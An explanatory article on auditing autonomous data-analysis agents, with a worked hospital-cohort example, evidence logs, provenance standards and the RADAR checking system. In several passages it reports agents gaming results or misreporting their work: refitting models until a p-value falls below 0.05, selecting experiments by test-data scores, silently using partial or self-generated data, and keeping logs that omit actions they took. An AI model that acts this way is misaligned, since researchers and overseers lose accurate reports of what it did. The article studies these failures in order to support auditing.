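# Auditing the work of autonomous data-analysis agents: how to record and check their cohorts, table joins and fitted models

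## What an autonomous analysis agent does and what an audit must establish

An autonomous data-analysis agent, or analysis agent, is a language-model system that receives data and a question, plans an analysis, writes and runs code, reads the output and revises until it reports a result. Social scientists report using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex most. Auditing an agent's work means reconstructing what it did to the data and judging whether the number it reported is credible.

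*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025), a survey of tests for AI data-analysis systems, distinguishes assistants from agents by who controls the sequence of steps. A person working with an assistant keeps that control and hands over well-defined pieces. An agent works out the sequence itself, and may consult a person at every step, only at the end, or never. Who controls the sequence determines who made the choices an auditor must check. A researcher who asks an assistant for code that drops patients under 18 has chosen the age limit. But if the researcher asks an agent whether a drug works, the agent may set an age limit without the researcher ever learning of it.

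### How many researchers use them

The most direct figures on researchers' use of coding agents come from a survey by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, published by Anthropic as *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). In late February and March 2026, they asked 1,260 quantitative social scientists whether they used an AI coding assistant integrated into their command line (the window where a user types text instructions to the computer) more than once a week. A follow-up question checked which tool they meant. The share who did was 20% overall, 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite the 20% and 39% figures as evidence that empirical researchers now delegate large parts of their analysis.

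Those percentages may be too high, because the invitation offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably drew people already curious about AI. Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers themselves expect their respondents to be heavier users than the people who did not answer. But the question also missed anyone who used an agent only through a desktop app, which would make the percentages too low. Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, put the share at about 2.1% in February 2026 among scientists whose GitHub accounts link to a researcher identifier. That figure covers only one tool but all the sciences, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to, but the survey's 20% is surely not the rate for science as a whole.

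Both figures are also old for such a fast-changing market. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's usage data, that the number of weekly Codex users, including non-researchers, grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Over the same months, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, and longer tasks leave more of the choices to the agent.

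Data analysis is a large part of the work researchers delegate to AI. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. They date from August and September 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news summary, and 78,000 took place in Claude Code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported that data analysis accounted for 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions and 33.7% of the sessions in Anthropic's other Claude products, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time.

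Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one request in three. It is hard to know how closely they checked the other responses, because they may have read some of them carefully outside the chat, which usage logs would not show.

### A hospital example with a known answer

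In an invented example, a hospital database holds 1,000 patients with a diagnosis code for heart failure. For 150 of them, heart failure is only a secondary diagnosis, meaning the hospital admitted them for another reason, such as a broken hip. Another 50 died in hospital, so they could not start a drug after discharge or be readmitted. Excluding these two groups leaves 1,000 − 150 − 50 = 800 patients, all discharged alive after a stay for heart failure. The question is whether starting drug A within 30 days of discharge lowers the chance of readmission within 90 days of discharge.

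In these invented data, readmission does not depend on drug A, so an analysis that finds a clear benefit or harm either contains an error or used an unlucky sample. Statisticians test methods on simulated data of this kind. For instance, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich simulated datasets of 2,000 participants in which the treatment variable enters none of the equations for employment, earnings or health, so every true effect is exactly zero.

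The 800 patients are the *cohort*, the set of people or records that an analysis includes, together with the rules and dates that define that set. The definition includes the rules because two analysts can both write "heart-failure patients" when one means 1,000 people and the other means 800.

Hospitals rarely keep all their data in one table. Suppose this one has a table of stays and a table of prescriptions. The *grain* of a table is what one row stands for, here a hospital stay in the first table and a prescription in the second. The same patient can have several rows in either. To find out who started drug A, an analyst has to combine the tables with a *join*, which matches values in columns that both tables share, called *keys*. In this example the key is the patient number, so the join places a prescription for patient 417 beside that patient's hospital stay.

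"The effect of drug A" is still too vague to compute. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. One reasonable choice is the share of the 800 patients who would return within 90 days if all of them started drug A within 30 days, minus the share who would return if none did. The true value of this difference is zero. An analyst could instead estimate the ratio of the two shares, whose true value is one, or the difference among patients over 75. Each of these is a different estimand with its own correct answer.

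A *specification* is one complete set of choices about cohort, variables, model and method of inference. For the hospital, it might consist of the 800 patients, readmission within 90 days as a yes-or-no outcome, drug A as the treatment, age and sex as further variables, a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) and a 95% confidence interval. Adding kidney function to the variables would create a second specification. Gunsilius and colleagues write an analysis as a pair, *q* = (*M*, *H*₀), where *M* is the statistical model and *H*₀ is the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject. In this example, the null hypothesis would be that drug A makes no difference. Decisions about which records to keep and how to build the outcome are part of the pair because they change the population and the quantity that the hypothesis concerns.

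### One run from prompt to report

A run begins with a prompt and a folder of data. The prompt can specify the whole analysis, including the model and the test, or it can be as loose as "find me something interesting", an example from Gunsilius and colleagues. Most prompts presumably fall between the two. The hospital's prompt might be one sentence asking whether drug A reduces readmissions, and its folder might hold the two tables and a codebook that explains their columns.

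A language model only produces text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. A surrounding program, the *harness*, turns it into an agent. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, the harness sends the model a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's prompt. When the model answers in a prescribed format that names a tool, such as a command to run a script, the harness executes the command, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

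In the hospital run, the agent might use the first few turns to print the opening rows of each table. It then writes a script that selects patients by diagnosis code and joins the prescriptions to the stays. The script crashes, perhaps because one table stores its dates as text. The model receives the error message and writes a new version that converts the dates. The agent then fits a first regression. It may add variables, look at the new estimate and choose between the two estimates before it writes its report.

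Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, lists much the same steps for a question about education and political participation: Claude Code loads and examines the data, cleans them, runs regressions, draws the graphs and saves the tables. He writes that it fits whatever model the user asks for and that, without such an instruction, "it will guess, usually correctly". An audit is meant to catch the wrong guesses, which can occur well before the regression. In the standard division of data science that Testini and colleagues use, *data preparation* (the selection, cleaning and transformation that build the final dataset) comes before *modelling*, and the agent defines the cohort and joins the tables during preparation. The agent's loop repairs crashes because they produce error messages, but a wrong value can appear in the output without one. Galiani, López and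 Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents remove almost all failures that produce an error but only about half of those that don't.

Four things can remain when the run is over:

- the report, with the estimate and some account of the method
- the code, often in several versions
- the output files, such as tables, figures and the dataset that the agent built
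- the transcript, the raw sequence of messages, code and tool outputs

The model's parameters do not change during use, and it keeps no memory between runs except for notes that some harnesses save to files and feed back in. If an auditor asks a month later why 150 patients are missing, the model will compose a new answer from whatever text the auditor supplies, even if the answer sounds like a recollection.

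How much of the rest is kept depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic, the vendor, states in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) that its research app attaches to each figure the exact code and software environment behind it, a plain-language description and the full message history. Even a full set of files may lack a plain statement of the specification. Gunsilius and colleagues observe that an agent can deliver a summary, numbers and code without stating its model or null hypothesis. Their remedy is a fixed prompt, sent after the analysis is complete, that asks the agent to state both without revising anything.

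### The three questions of an audit

An audit has to establish what the agent did, whether that was correct for the question asked, and whether the agent chose the analysis because of its result.

An audit must establish what the agent did. If the report gives a cohort of 800 patients, the auditor wants to see the code that reduced the original 1,000 to 800, and to confirm that this version of the code, not an earlier draft, produced the estimate.

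Checking whether an analysis is correct requires knowledge from outside the files. Suppose the agent documented every step accurately but forgot to remove the 50 patients who died in hospital. Those patients could not start drug A after discharge or be readmitted, so the analysis counts them as untreated patients who stayed out of hospital, which makes a useless drug look harmful. To catch this error, the auditor has to know what question the analysis was meant to answer and how deaths in hospital affect the answer.

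The third question stays open even when the first two have good answers, because an agent that looked at several defensible results before picking one has weakened the evidence that result provides. But an auditor who starts with the third question is assuming the answers to the first two. For example, the correction that Gunsilius and colleagues propose for this problem assumes that the code correctly implements the analysis and that the agent accurately states which analysis it ran, an assumption they call "trust your agent". They also assume that the test would be valid if the analysis had been fixed in advance.

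### Re-execution and replay

Running an analysis again can mean two procedures, which give different information. *Re-execution* runs the agent's saved code on the saved data, without a language model. With the same software and random seeds, the code should return the same number. If it doesn't, either the reported figure came from somewhere else or the saved files are incomplete.

*Replay* runs the agent again from the original prompt, so that it makes its choices afresh. Language models sample their words from a predicted distribution, so the same prompt and data can lead to a different cohort or regression. To make a replay fair, Gunsilius and colleagues keep the model, harness, tools, settings and any stored notes the same and start from a fresh copy of the folder. Replay also takes much longer than rerunning the finished code. In the experiment with the largest gap, the agent took about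 157,000 times longer to choose an analysis than the computer took to run the code.

How much replays diverge depends on the agent and the task. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) covers twenty independent runs of Claude Code and Codex. The agents tested whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same data that 73 human research teams had already analyzed for this question. Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code's varied substantially more, but both agents' estimates and conclusions were broadly in line with the human ones. By contrast, Gunsilius and colleagues found that one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, consistently chose the same specification on data from a well-known minimum-wage study. An auditor can therefore learn little from a single replay that matches the original without knowing how much that agent varies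 on that kind of task.

In the hospital example, a script that leaves in the 50 deaths fits its model to 850 patients, and every re-execution will return the same wrong estimate. This confirms only that the script produced the estimate. A replay might drop the 50, which would show that the agent could have made either choice, but the auditor would still have to work out which run was right. If ten replays all kept the deaths, they would all repeat the same mistake.

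## Why a finished analysis is hard to audit

A reviewer usually starts after the agent has stopped and works from what it left behind. That may be enough for ordinary software. Posit, which makes a data-analysis agent, notes in the abstract of a SciPy 2026 talk that a model writing software can also write tests and use the results to improve the code. In data analysis, it is often less clear whether the result is correct. Posit adds that when something looks odd, leading models tend to push on to finish the task, whereas a good analyst would slow down.

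### Errors that raise no exception

Programmers call an error that stops the run an *exception*. A *silent error* lets the code run without warning and produces a plausible but wrong result.

Suppose that 300 of the 800 hospital patients started drug A and 500 did not. Within 90 days, 75 of the treated patients and 125 of the untreated patients returned, so both rates are 25%. If the script fails to exclude 50 untreated patients who died in hospital, the untreated group grows to 550 and its rate falls to 125/550, or 22.7%. The agent then reports that drug A raises the readmission rate by 2.3 percentage points. This result is believable for a drug study, and the output gives the reviewer no reason to look for missing exclusions.

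Misreading a file can have the same effect. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly readings and no header row. The usual Python function for reading such files takes column names from the first row, so it turned a row of data into names. The join that followed inflated the table 260-fold without raising an exception. An automatic check on row counts caught the problem in a trial on 100 rows.

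Failures are often silent. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure.

A correct answer can come from a wrong computation, so a reviewer cannot infer from the answer that the computation was sound. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write database queries for 100 questions with known answers, using three different prompts. Depending on the prompt, 82 to 84 of the queries ran, but only 20 to 24 gave the right answer. When they compared the queries behind the correct answers with reference queries, 11 of 20, 13 of 22 and 11 of 24 failed the check for the three prompts. A query that doesn't exclude trial accounts, for example, still gives the right total if the table contains none. The samples are small, the model is weak, and the check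 may have rejected some queries that reached the answer by a different but valid route. I would not expect the same rates from a stronger agent.

### What a written method leaves open

The hospital agent might describe its method in one sentence: "We identified 800 patients discharged after a stay for heart failure and estimated the effect of drug A with a logistic regression adjusted for age and sex." A reviewer who tries to rebuild the analysis from that sentence has to guess at details, and the code will run whichever way they guess. If a patient had two stays, which one starts the 90 days? Did the agent enter age as a number or in ten-year bands? Did it treat a prescription with no date as no prescription?

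In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how far such guesses can move a result. They asked AI agents to reproduce a 2022 astronomy paper by Rix and colleagues on old, metal-poor stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The agents reproduced the paper's main qualitative finding, that these stars concentrate towards the centre. They did not reproduce its estimate of how widely the stars spread, about 2.70 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light-years).

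The paper's description left three choices open: how to define the sample of stars, whether to include the region near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements. Wang and colleagues listed three ways to define the sample, which, combined with the two yes-or-no choices, gave 12 possible analyses. They fixed these in advance and ran them all in full, without using the published value of 2.70 kiloparsecs as a target. All 12 ran successfully and gave values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, or from 20% below the published value to 31% above it. Only one came close to the published value.

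A detail can be in a paper and still go unused, as happened with the distance correction. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth circles the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is one divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. Rix and colleagues gave a parallax correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds, this reduces the distance from 1/0.125 = 8 kiloparsecs to 1/0.145 = 6.9. The agents had read the number, but they did not recognize that it mattered for the later calculation until they saw its effect in the twelve results.

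Wang and colleagues also examined thirteen astronomy papers published in *Nature*. In eleven, they found at least one ambiguity that left a choice to anyone reproducing the result. In a study of how galaxies are distributed, for example, they could not find the number of angular bins. The count may overstate the gaps in the papers themselves, because some of the ambiguities came from faulty text extraction or incomplete access to supplementary material. A single ambiguity was also enough to count a paper, however little it affected the result. The study's own methods section is incomplete too, with placeholders where the names of the models, the random seeds and the number of runs should be.

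Papers written by AI systems can omit more basic facts, such as which data the system used. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Both sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the paper. The researchers then had a language model look for methodological flaws in the systems' work. It judged correctly 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

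### Discarded attempts

Suppose the hospital agent first fits a regression with age and sex and gets a p-value of 0.20. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if drug A does nothing.) It then adds kidney function, gets 0.04, saves the new script over the old one and reports the second result. A reviewer who runs the saved script will get 0.04 every time. The script is a complete and accurate record of the reported regression, but it doesn't show that the agent had already tried another model and got 0.20.

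The two systems that Luo and colleagues studied had this kind of selection built in. Both choose which experiments to report using an internal score that took account of results on the test data, which researchers normally set aside for the final assessment. The score systematically favoured experiments with strong test results, even when their training or validation results were weak. The reported experiment can look sound on its own because the flaw is in how the system selected it.

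### Data, notebooks and models that change

Hospitals keep editing their databases after an analysis is finished. If staff correct some diagnosis codes in May, a query that found 1,000 patients in April may find 1,012 in June. Without a copy of the April tables, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent miscounted or the data changed. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied the 2022 paper's stated selection rule and got nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The gap could come from different versions of the data, an unstated quality filter or an unstated rule for removing duplicates.

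Notebooks can make an analysis hard to audit even when the data stay fixed. A computational notebook is a document made of blocks of code, called cells, that a user or agent can run in any order. A cell's result stays in the computer's memory even after someone edits or deletes the cell. The hospital agent could run a cell that removes the 50 patients who died, delete that cell while tidying up, and fit its regression to the 800 patients still in memory. The reported estimate would be right, but running the saved notebook from top to bottom on a fresh computer would use all 850 patients and give a different estimate. The analysis would look wrong to the reviewer, who would have no way to find the missing step. Dutta and Moharir count this kind of hidden state, along with unlogged tool output and unspecified data versions, among the things that make a computation impossible to repeat.

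Once a vendor updates or withdraws the model behind an agent, replaying the analysis tests a different agent, whose choices are weak evidence of what the original would have done.

### Explanations written afterwards

If a reviewer asks why the hospital cohort leaves out 150 patients, the agent may answer that it was limiting the cohort to people admitted mainly for heart failure. That is a good reason, but it may not be why the agent excluded them. The agent may have copied the filter from an example in the codebook, or kept it because the result looked better. The reviewer learns from the answer that the choice is defensible, but not how the agent made it.

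Plain-language accounts can also differ from the code. In the database experiment, Dutta and Moharir checked whether each final answer followed from the executed query and from any description the model had given of it. When the model wrote only a query, 84 of 100 answers passed. When it first wrote a short summary of the steps it planned, only 67 passed, although almost as many queries ran. The model wrote each summary immediately before the query, so a long delay between them can't explain the lower pass rate.

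In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, the astronomers Gebran and Bentley (2026) had to describe a whole project from a summary that an AI agent wrote afterwards, without the underlying conversation logs. Their team of agents trained a neural network to predict a star's spectrum, the pattern of its light across wavelengths, from nine properties such as temperature and iron content. The agent that wrote the summary, called the Orchestrator, had coordinated the work by passing tasks to eight specialist roles.

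According to that summary, the agents first measured an average prediction error of about 0.024, then noticed that the test had used different scaling files from the training. These files convert the data to a standard range, so training and testing must use the same ones. With the right files, the error fell by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.003681. But the two sets of files also stored numbers at different precision, and without the raw results of both tests, the astronomers could not say how much of the improvement came from each difference.

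Gebran and Bentley are unusually frank about what else they could not establish:

- They had no random seed or list of assignments for the split between training and test data, so nobody can recreate the split exactly.
- They could not link every result to the notebook, saved model, scaling files and command that produced it.
- The agents compared the chosen network with four alternatives, but the training records are incomplete and the Orchestrator reported leaving plots of failures out of the figures.
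- They did not know how often people had intervened.

The value 0.003681 may well be correct. The astronomers reviewed the agents' explanation and approved the figure, but a reader's only evidence of how the correction happened is a summary by one of the agents.

### Questions with more than one reading

The question "Does drug A reduce readmissions?" could refer to any return to hospital or only to returns for heart failure, within 30 days or 90. An agent that chooses 30 days may do the analysis correctly and still give the wrong answer if the hospital meant 90. If the report does not mention the choice, the reviewer may not realize that the agent made one.

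*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such questions, using ambiguous versions of 112 prediction tasks from two existing benchmarks. In 51 tasks, the researchers hid which column the agent should predict. One of these originally asked for the number of bike rentals, in a column called "count". The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added an invented column "val_2" with the same overall distribution of values, and told the agent to "predict value". In the other 61, they removed the scoring rule, so an agent might not know, for instance, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Language models and human reviewers checked that each ambiguous version had at least two reasonable readings.

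Five models, ranging from GPT-5.4 Nano to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted every task in its original form, in an ambiguous form, and in the ambiguous form with the chance to ask one question. When the task was ambiguous and they could not ask, they predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. Guessing between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about 50% of the time, so these percentages are weak evidence of the agents' skill. Gemini 3 Flash decided that the two bike columns were casual and registered riders and predicted their sum.

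More important for an auditor, the agents almost never presented their guesses as assumptions the user could change. GPT-5.4 did so in only 4% of its final answers, and the other four models never did. Yet Gemini 3 Flash explicitly named the ambiguity in its working in 64% of the column runs that the researchers could assess, and GPT-5.4 did in 30%. When the scoring rule was missing, the agents hardly ever mentioned this in their working, even vaguely.

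Asking one question greatly reduced the share of runs with the wrong column, to between 2% and 24%. But most of the models were poor at judging when to ask. When simply allowed to ask a question, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one on every task, including the clear ones. When told that unnecessary questions would be penalized, it asked on only 5% of the tasks with a missing scoring rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with the same warning on the column tasks, asking on 94% of the ambiguous ones and none of the clear ones.

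Stoisser and colleagues made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, and real tables usually have more informative column names than "val_1", so their percentages don't estimate how often agents misread ordinary requests. Their system for answering questions was always available and truthful, but a busy colleague may not be.

### Transcripts too long to read

A reviewer looking for an ambiguity that the agent noticed but did not report would naturally search the transcript. In the hospital run, the line that drops the 150 patients might sit among thousands of lines of printed tables, error messages and abandoned drafts, with nothing to mark it as important. Users now give agents longer tasks, which makes such a line even harder to find.

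Researchers who study agents face the same problem. The main comparison in *Ambig-DS* required 1,680 runs (112 tasks × 5 models × 3 conditions), and Stoisser and colleagues used language models to help classify them. For tasks with a missing scoring rule, they took the majority verdict of five such judgements on each run, and a human reviewer who checked the labels changed 5.9% of them. That seems accurate enough for comparing models, but an auditor of a single analysis needs to know whether the label for that analysis is wrong. When Luo and colleagues gave a language model the logs and code, it still misjudged about a quarter of the cases (74% accuracy).

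### Do human analysts keep better records?

Human analysts often leave poor records too. People wrote the eleven ambiguous *Nature* papers, and human analysts also overwrite scripts, lose random seeds, forget regressions they tried months earlier and give tidy reasons for choices they made in a hurry. If a reviewer receives only a finished paper, I see little reason to trust its account of the method more just because a human wrote it rather than an agent.

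But human authors write for readers who share their training, which makes some omissions less harmful. Wang and colleagues suggest that an experienced astronomer might have found the use of the parallax correction obvious. The agents did not, even though they had read the number. When an expert's report omits a routine step, a colleague can reasonably guess that the expert took it, but the same guess is riskier when an agent wrote the report.

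Agents also produce analyses faster than people can review them. Gebran and Bentley estimate that their project went from analysis to a first draft in less than a week, although it started from an existing database and notebooks and they had no human team for comparison. A hospital could get fifty analyses from an agent in the time an analyst needs for one, but its reviewers would have no more time to check them. Mistakes may also repeat across those analyses, because agents built on similar models can share blind spots, while the mistakes of ten human analysts would probably be more varied.

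The strongest reason to expect more from agents than from human analysts is that an agent's work can be recorded almost completely. An agent can act on the data only through commands that its harness carries out, so the harness can save every command and its output, including the failures. A human analyst's work cannot be recorded this fully, because a person may look at a chart, discuss it with a colleague and decide to drop a subgroup without typing anything. A full transcript of an agent's run would show which results the agent had received before it made a choice, though not the computation inside the model that led to that choice.

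Even when agents communicate in writing, someone has to save the record. The agents in the stellar project exchanged assignments, file locations and reviews in written chats, but the astronomers had only the Orchestrator's summary to work from when they described what had happened.

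## Deciding what to record while the agent works

An *evidence log* records the agent's inputs, operations, observations, stated reasons and discarded attempts as it works, so that a reviewer can reconstruct the analysis. A transcript contains much of this, but it may show that the agent loaded a file without showing which version, or that it applied a filter without showing how many patients the filter removed. The evidence log includes these details and gives every step the same fields, so a reviewer can search for each step that dropped patients instead of reading thousands of lines.

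The team has to choose the fields before the run, because nobody can add a row count later if the intermediate table is gone. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this point for rules that a program can check. Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or there is too little information to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the outcome is always the third, however many events the log holds. For example, if the hospital requires the agent to finalize its cohort before it sees any estimate of drug A's effect, a log with ten thousand entries but no times or step numbers can't show whether the agent complied.

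### The fields of an evidence log

The first four fields in this table describe the whole run, so the log needs them only once unless one of them changes partway through. The other fields need an entry for each step.

| Field | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact request, standing instructions and any later messages from the user | Which choices did the user make, and which did the agent make? |
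| Model and settings | Model version, harness version, tools, sampling settings, stored notes | Which agent did the work, and could someone replay it? |
| Data fingerprints | A hash of every input file | Does the reviewer have the data that the agent used? |
| Software environment | Versions of the language and packages, random seeds | Should re-execution return the same number? |
| Operation | The full code or query, with its arguments | What did the agent do at this step? |
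| Inputs and output | The tables that the step read and wrote, with hashes | Which earlier steps does this one depend on? |
| Row counts | Rows before and after, and what one row stands for | How many records did the step add or remove? |
| Observations | What the agent inspected, and how much of it | Did the agent have grounds for its choice? |
| Reason and alternatives | The agent's explanation, written before the step runs | Is the choice defensible, and did the agent notice another option? |
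| Specifications fitted | Every model with its estimate, including the dropped ones | Did the agent choose the analysis for its result? |

A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so two files with matching hashes are, for all practical purposes, identical. In the earlier example, where staff corrected diagnosis codes in May, the hash of the June table wouldn't match the one in the April log. The mismatch would show that the data had changed, but an auditor would need a copy of the April table to see which patients the change affected.

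The observations field should state whether the agent checked all the rows or only some of them. If the agent saw no deaths in the first 100 of 850 rows, it has learned little about the other 750, and it would need to count every value in the column to know whether anyone died.

If the agent is asked for its reason before a step runs, the result of that step can't shape the explanation. The benefit is limited, because the agent may still give a reason that played no part in its choice.

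The harness should fill in every field except the reason and the alternatives. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent by default writes its own log, and nothing else records each action. In the paper's example, the agent's log lists three emails, but an independent gateway's record shows it sent four. A data-analysis agent could also leave a regression out of its log, even by accident.

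Saving every command isn't enough to get the row count after each filter. If the agent runs one Python script that filters the patients five times, the harness records one command and whatever the script prints. The team has to either make the agent submit each filter as a separate operation or add code to the script that counts the rows after each one.

### A sample entry

In the hospital example, the agent has removed the 150 patients with a secondary diagnosis and has 850 left. The next step removes the 50 who died in hospital. Its log entry could look like this:

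```
step:          14
time:          2026-04-12 10:42:07
operation:     SQL query
arguments:     SELECT * FROM cohort_850
               WHERE discharge_status <> 'died'
input:         cohort_850, from step 11 (hash 7c1e...)
output:        cohort_800 (hash e09b...)
one row is:    a patient, in both tables
rows:          850 in, 800 out, 50 removed
inspected:     discharge_status in all 850 rows (step 13):
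               home 610, care facility 190, died 50, missing 0
reason:        Patients who died in hospital cannot start drug A
               after discharge or be readmitted.
alternatives:  Keep them and count them as not readmitted.
               Rejected: this would lower the untreated group's rate.
drug effects
estimated
so far:        none
```

The count of missing values matters because SQL, the standard language for database queries, never treats a comparison with a missing value as true. This filter would therefore also drop any patient whose discharge status is blank. If 45 patients had died and 5 had no status, the step would still have removed 50 rows and left 800. The row counts would look right even though the agent had lost 5 patients who may have gone home alive.

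The last line helps show whether the agent chose its cohort to get a particular result. It should read "none" when the agent has seen no estimates, because a blank could also mean that nobody recorded them. Nian and colleagues found the same problem in their measure of how much of a run a log covers. The measure cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. They suggest explicitly marking when each phase begins and ends.

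A reviewer can confirm from this entry what the agent did and the reason it gave. Whether to exclude the 50 patients still depends on the estimand. For instance, if the hospital wanted to count death in hospital as a bad outcome, it would need a different cohort and a different start date for the drug.

### What general standards supply

*Provenance* is the record of which data and operations produced a given result. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, has a general format for provenance called PROV. W3C's *Prov-dm* describes how people, activities and entities, such as files, contribute to a piece of data. Dublin Core, a metadata organization, lists definitions in which an activity acts on entities over a period of time and an agent is responsible for that activity. An agent in this sense could be the hospital's analyst as well as the AI system.

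PROV connects these with relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from". Step 14 used the table of 850 patients and generated the table of 800, so the second table was derived from the first. A reviewer can follow these links backwards from the reported estimate to the original hospital tables. W3C has endorsed the format as a Recommendation, a stable document that others can build on.

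These relations don't cover row counts, how complete an inspection was or why the agent applied a filter, so a team has to add its own fields for them. PROV can store a discarded attempt, such as the regression with the p-value of 0.20, as an activity, but a reviewer who traces the reported 0.04 backwards won't reach it, because the agent didn't derive the reported result from the discarded one.

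OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for the records that software produces while it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify what to record each time a program calls a model or an agent uses a tool. Some of the fields would help an auditor. For example, the model that the user requested, such as "gpt-4", has a separate field from the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". Anyone planning a replay needs to know which model answered.

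OpenTelemetry's specification leaves out most content by default. For a tool call, it requires the type of operation, plus the type of error if the call failed, and recommends the tool's name. The software records the call's arguments and result only if someone opts in, and the same goes for the standing instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the definitions of its tools. OpenTelemetry's reasons for not recording this content automatically are storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access controls.

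With the default settings, the record of step 14 would show that the agent used a database tool at 10:42 and that no error occurred. It would omit the query and both row counts. Such a record can reveal crashes, which agents usually repair anyway, but not silent errors. Turning on the optional fields would add the query and its output, but the log would still lack data fingerprints and, unless the agent printed them, row counts.

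The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for them. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new version had no official release as of 21 August 2026 and that recording content was still opt-in. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells AI monitoring tools.

Nian and colleagues take a different approach and ask developers to disclose what their logs can support. Their *Auditability Card* has six questions:

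- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases of a run does the record cover, including retries and approvals?
- Which rules can a program check from the record?
- How far can a reviewer trace responsibility for an action?
- What protects the record from later changes?
- What happens if logs are missing?

They fill in a sample card for Aegis, a program from their own group that checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis records every call's arguments, output, time and decision. It only partly traces who delegated a task to whom, and it cannot recover missing logs. The card makes such gaps easy to see, but its questions are too general for data analysis. An agent that runs everything through one Python tool could answer all six questions well without recording how many patients it dropped.

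Tools for better records already exist. USC's *The Auditable AI Ecosystem* lists a package that records what each of an agent's decisions relied on. Developers publish such evidence much less often than code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 working systems that automate some part of research and found that 83% (about 20) release their code, but only 38% (about 9) release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and mostly covers machine-learning research. Some teams may also keep traces that they don't publish, but an outside reviewer can't use those.

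### RADAR, a system that records and checks each step

*Fail Loudly* introduces RADAR, a system that makes an agent submit its work as separate operations and uses the resulting records to catch mistakes during the run.

Before anyone asks a question, RADAR examines each file and writes a *source card*. The card lists the file's location, columns and typical values, and notes whether RADAR inspected the whole file or only part of it. Sheets in a workbook get separate descriptions because they may contain unrelated tables. When a question arrives, a language model identifies the pieces of information needed to answer it. RADAR searches the cards for each piece, and the model selects the files that look relevant. The agent then receives extracts with their exact locations and a note of what RADAR left out.

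From then on, the agent acts through eight operators, each with its own arguments and its own record:

| Operator | What it does | What RADAR records |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Finds files by topic or path | Paths of the files |
| Bash | Inspects files with shell commands | Output and whether the command succeeded |
| Scan | Loads a table | Source, columns, row count and a preview |
| UnionScan | Stacks several tables into one | Source labels and a description of the new table |
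| Probe | Inspects columns | Frequency of each value, ranges and share missing |
| Query | Runs SQL | Columns, row count and visible rows of the result |
| Python | Runs other code | Values, printed output and details of files |
| Answer | Submits the result | Whether it has the right type and the required files |

After each operation, RADAR saves an *execution record* with the arguments, the inputs the agent declared and the observations in the last column. Later checks use these records. For example, if the agent has used Probe to list the values in a column, RADAR can compare the next query with that list.

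One check rejects a filter that looks for a value the column doesn't contain. RADAR applies it only after a complete listing of the column, since a value missing from a preview may appear further down. Let *L* be the list of non-missing values that Probe returned, *d* the number of distinct non-missing values in the column, and τ the largest number that RADAR will list. The listing is complete when

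0 < *d* ≤ τ and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*.

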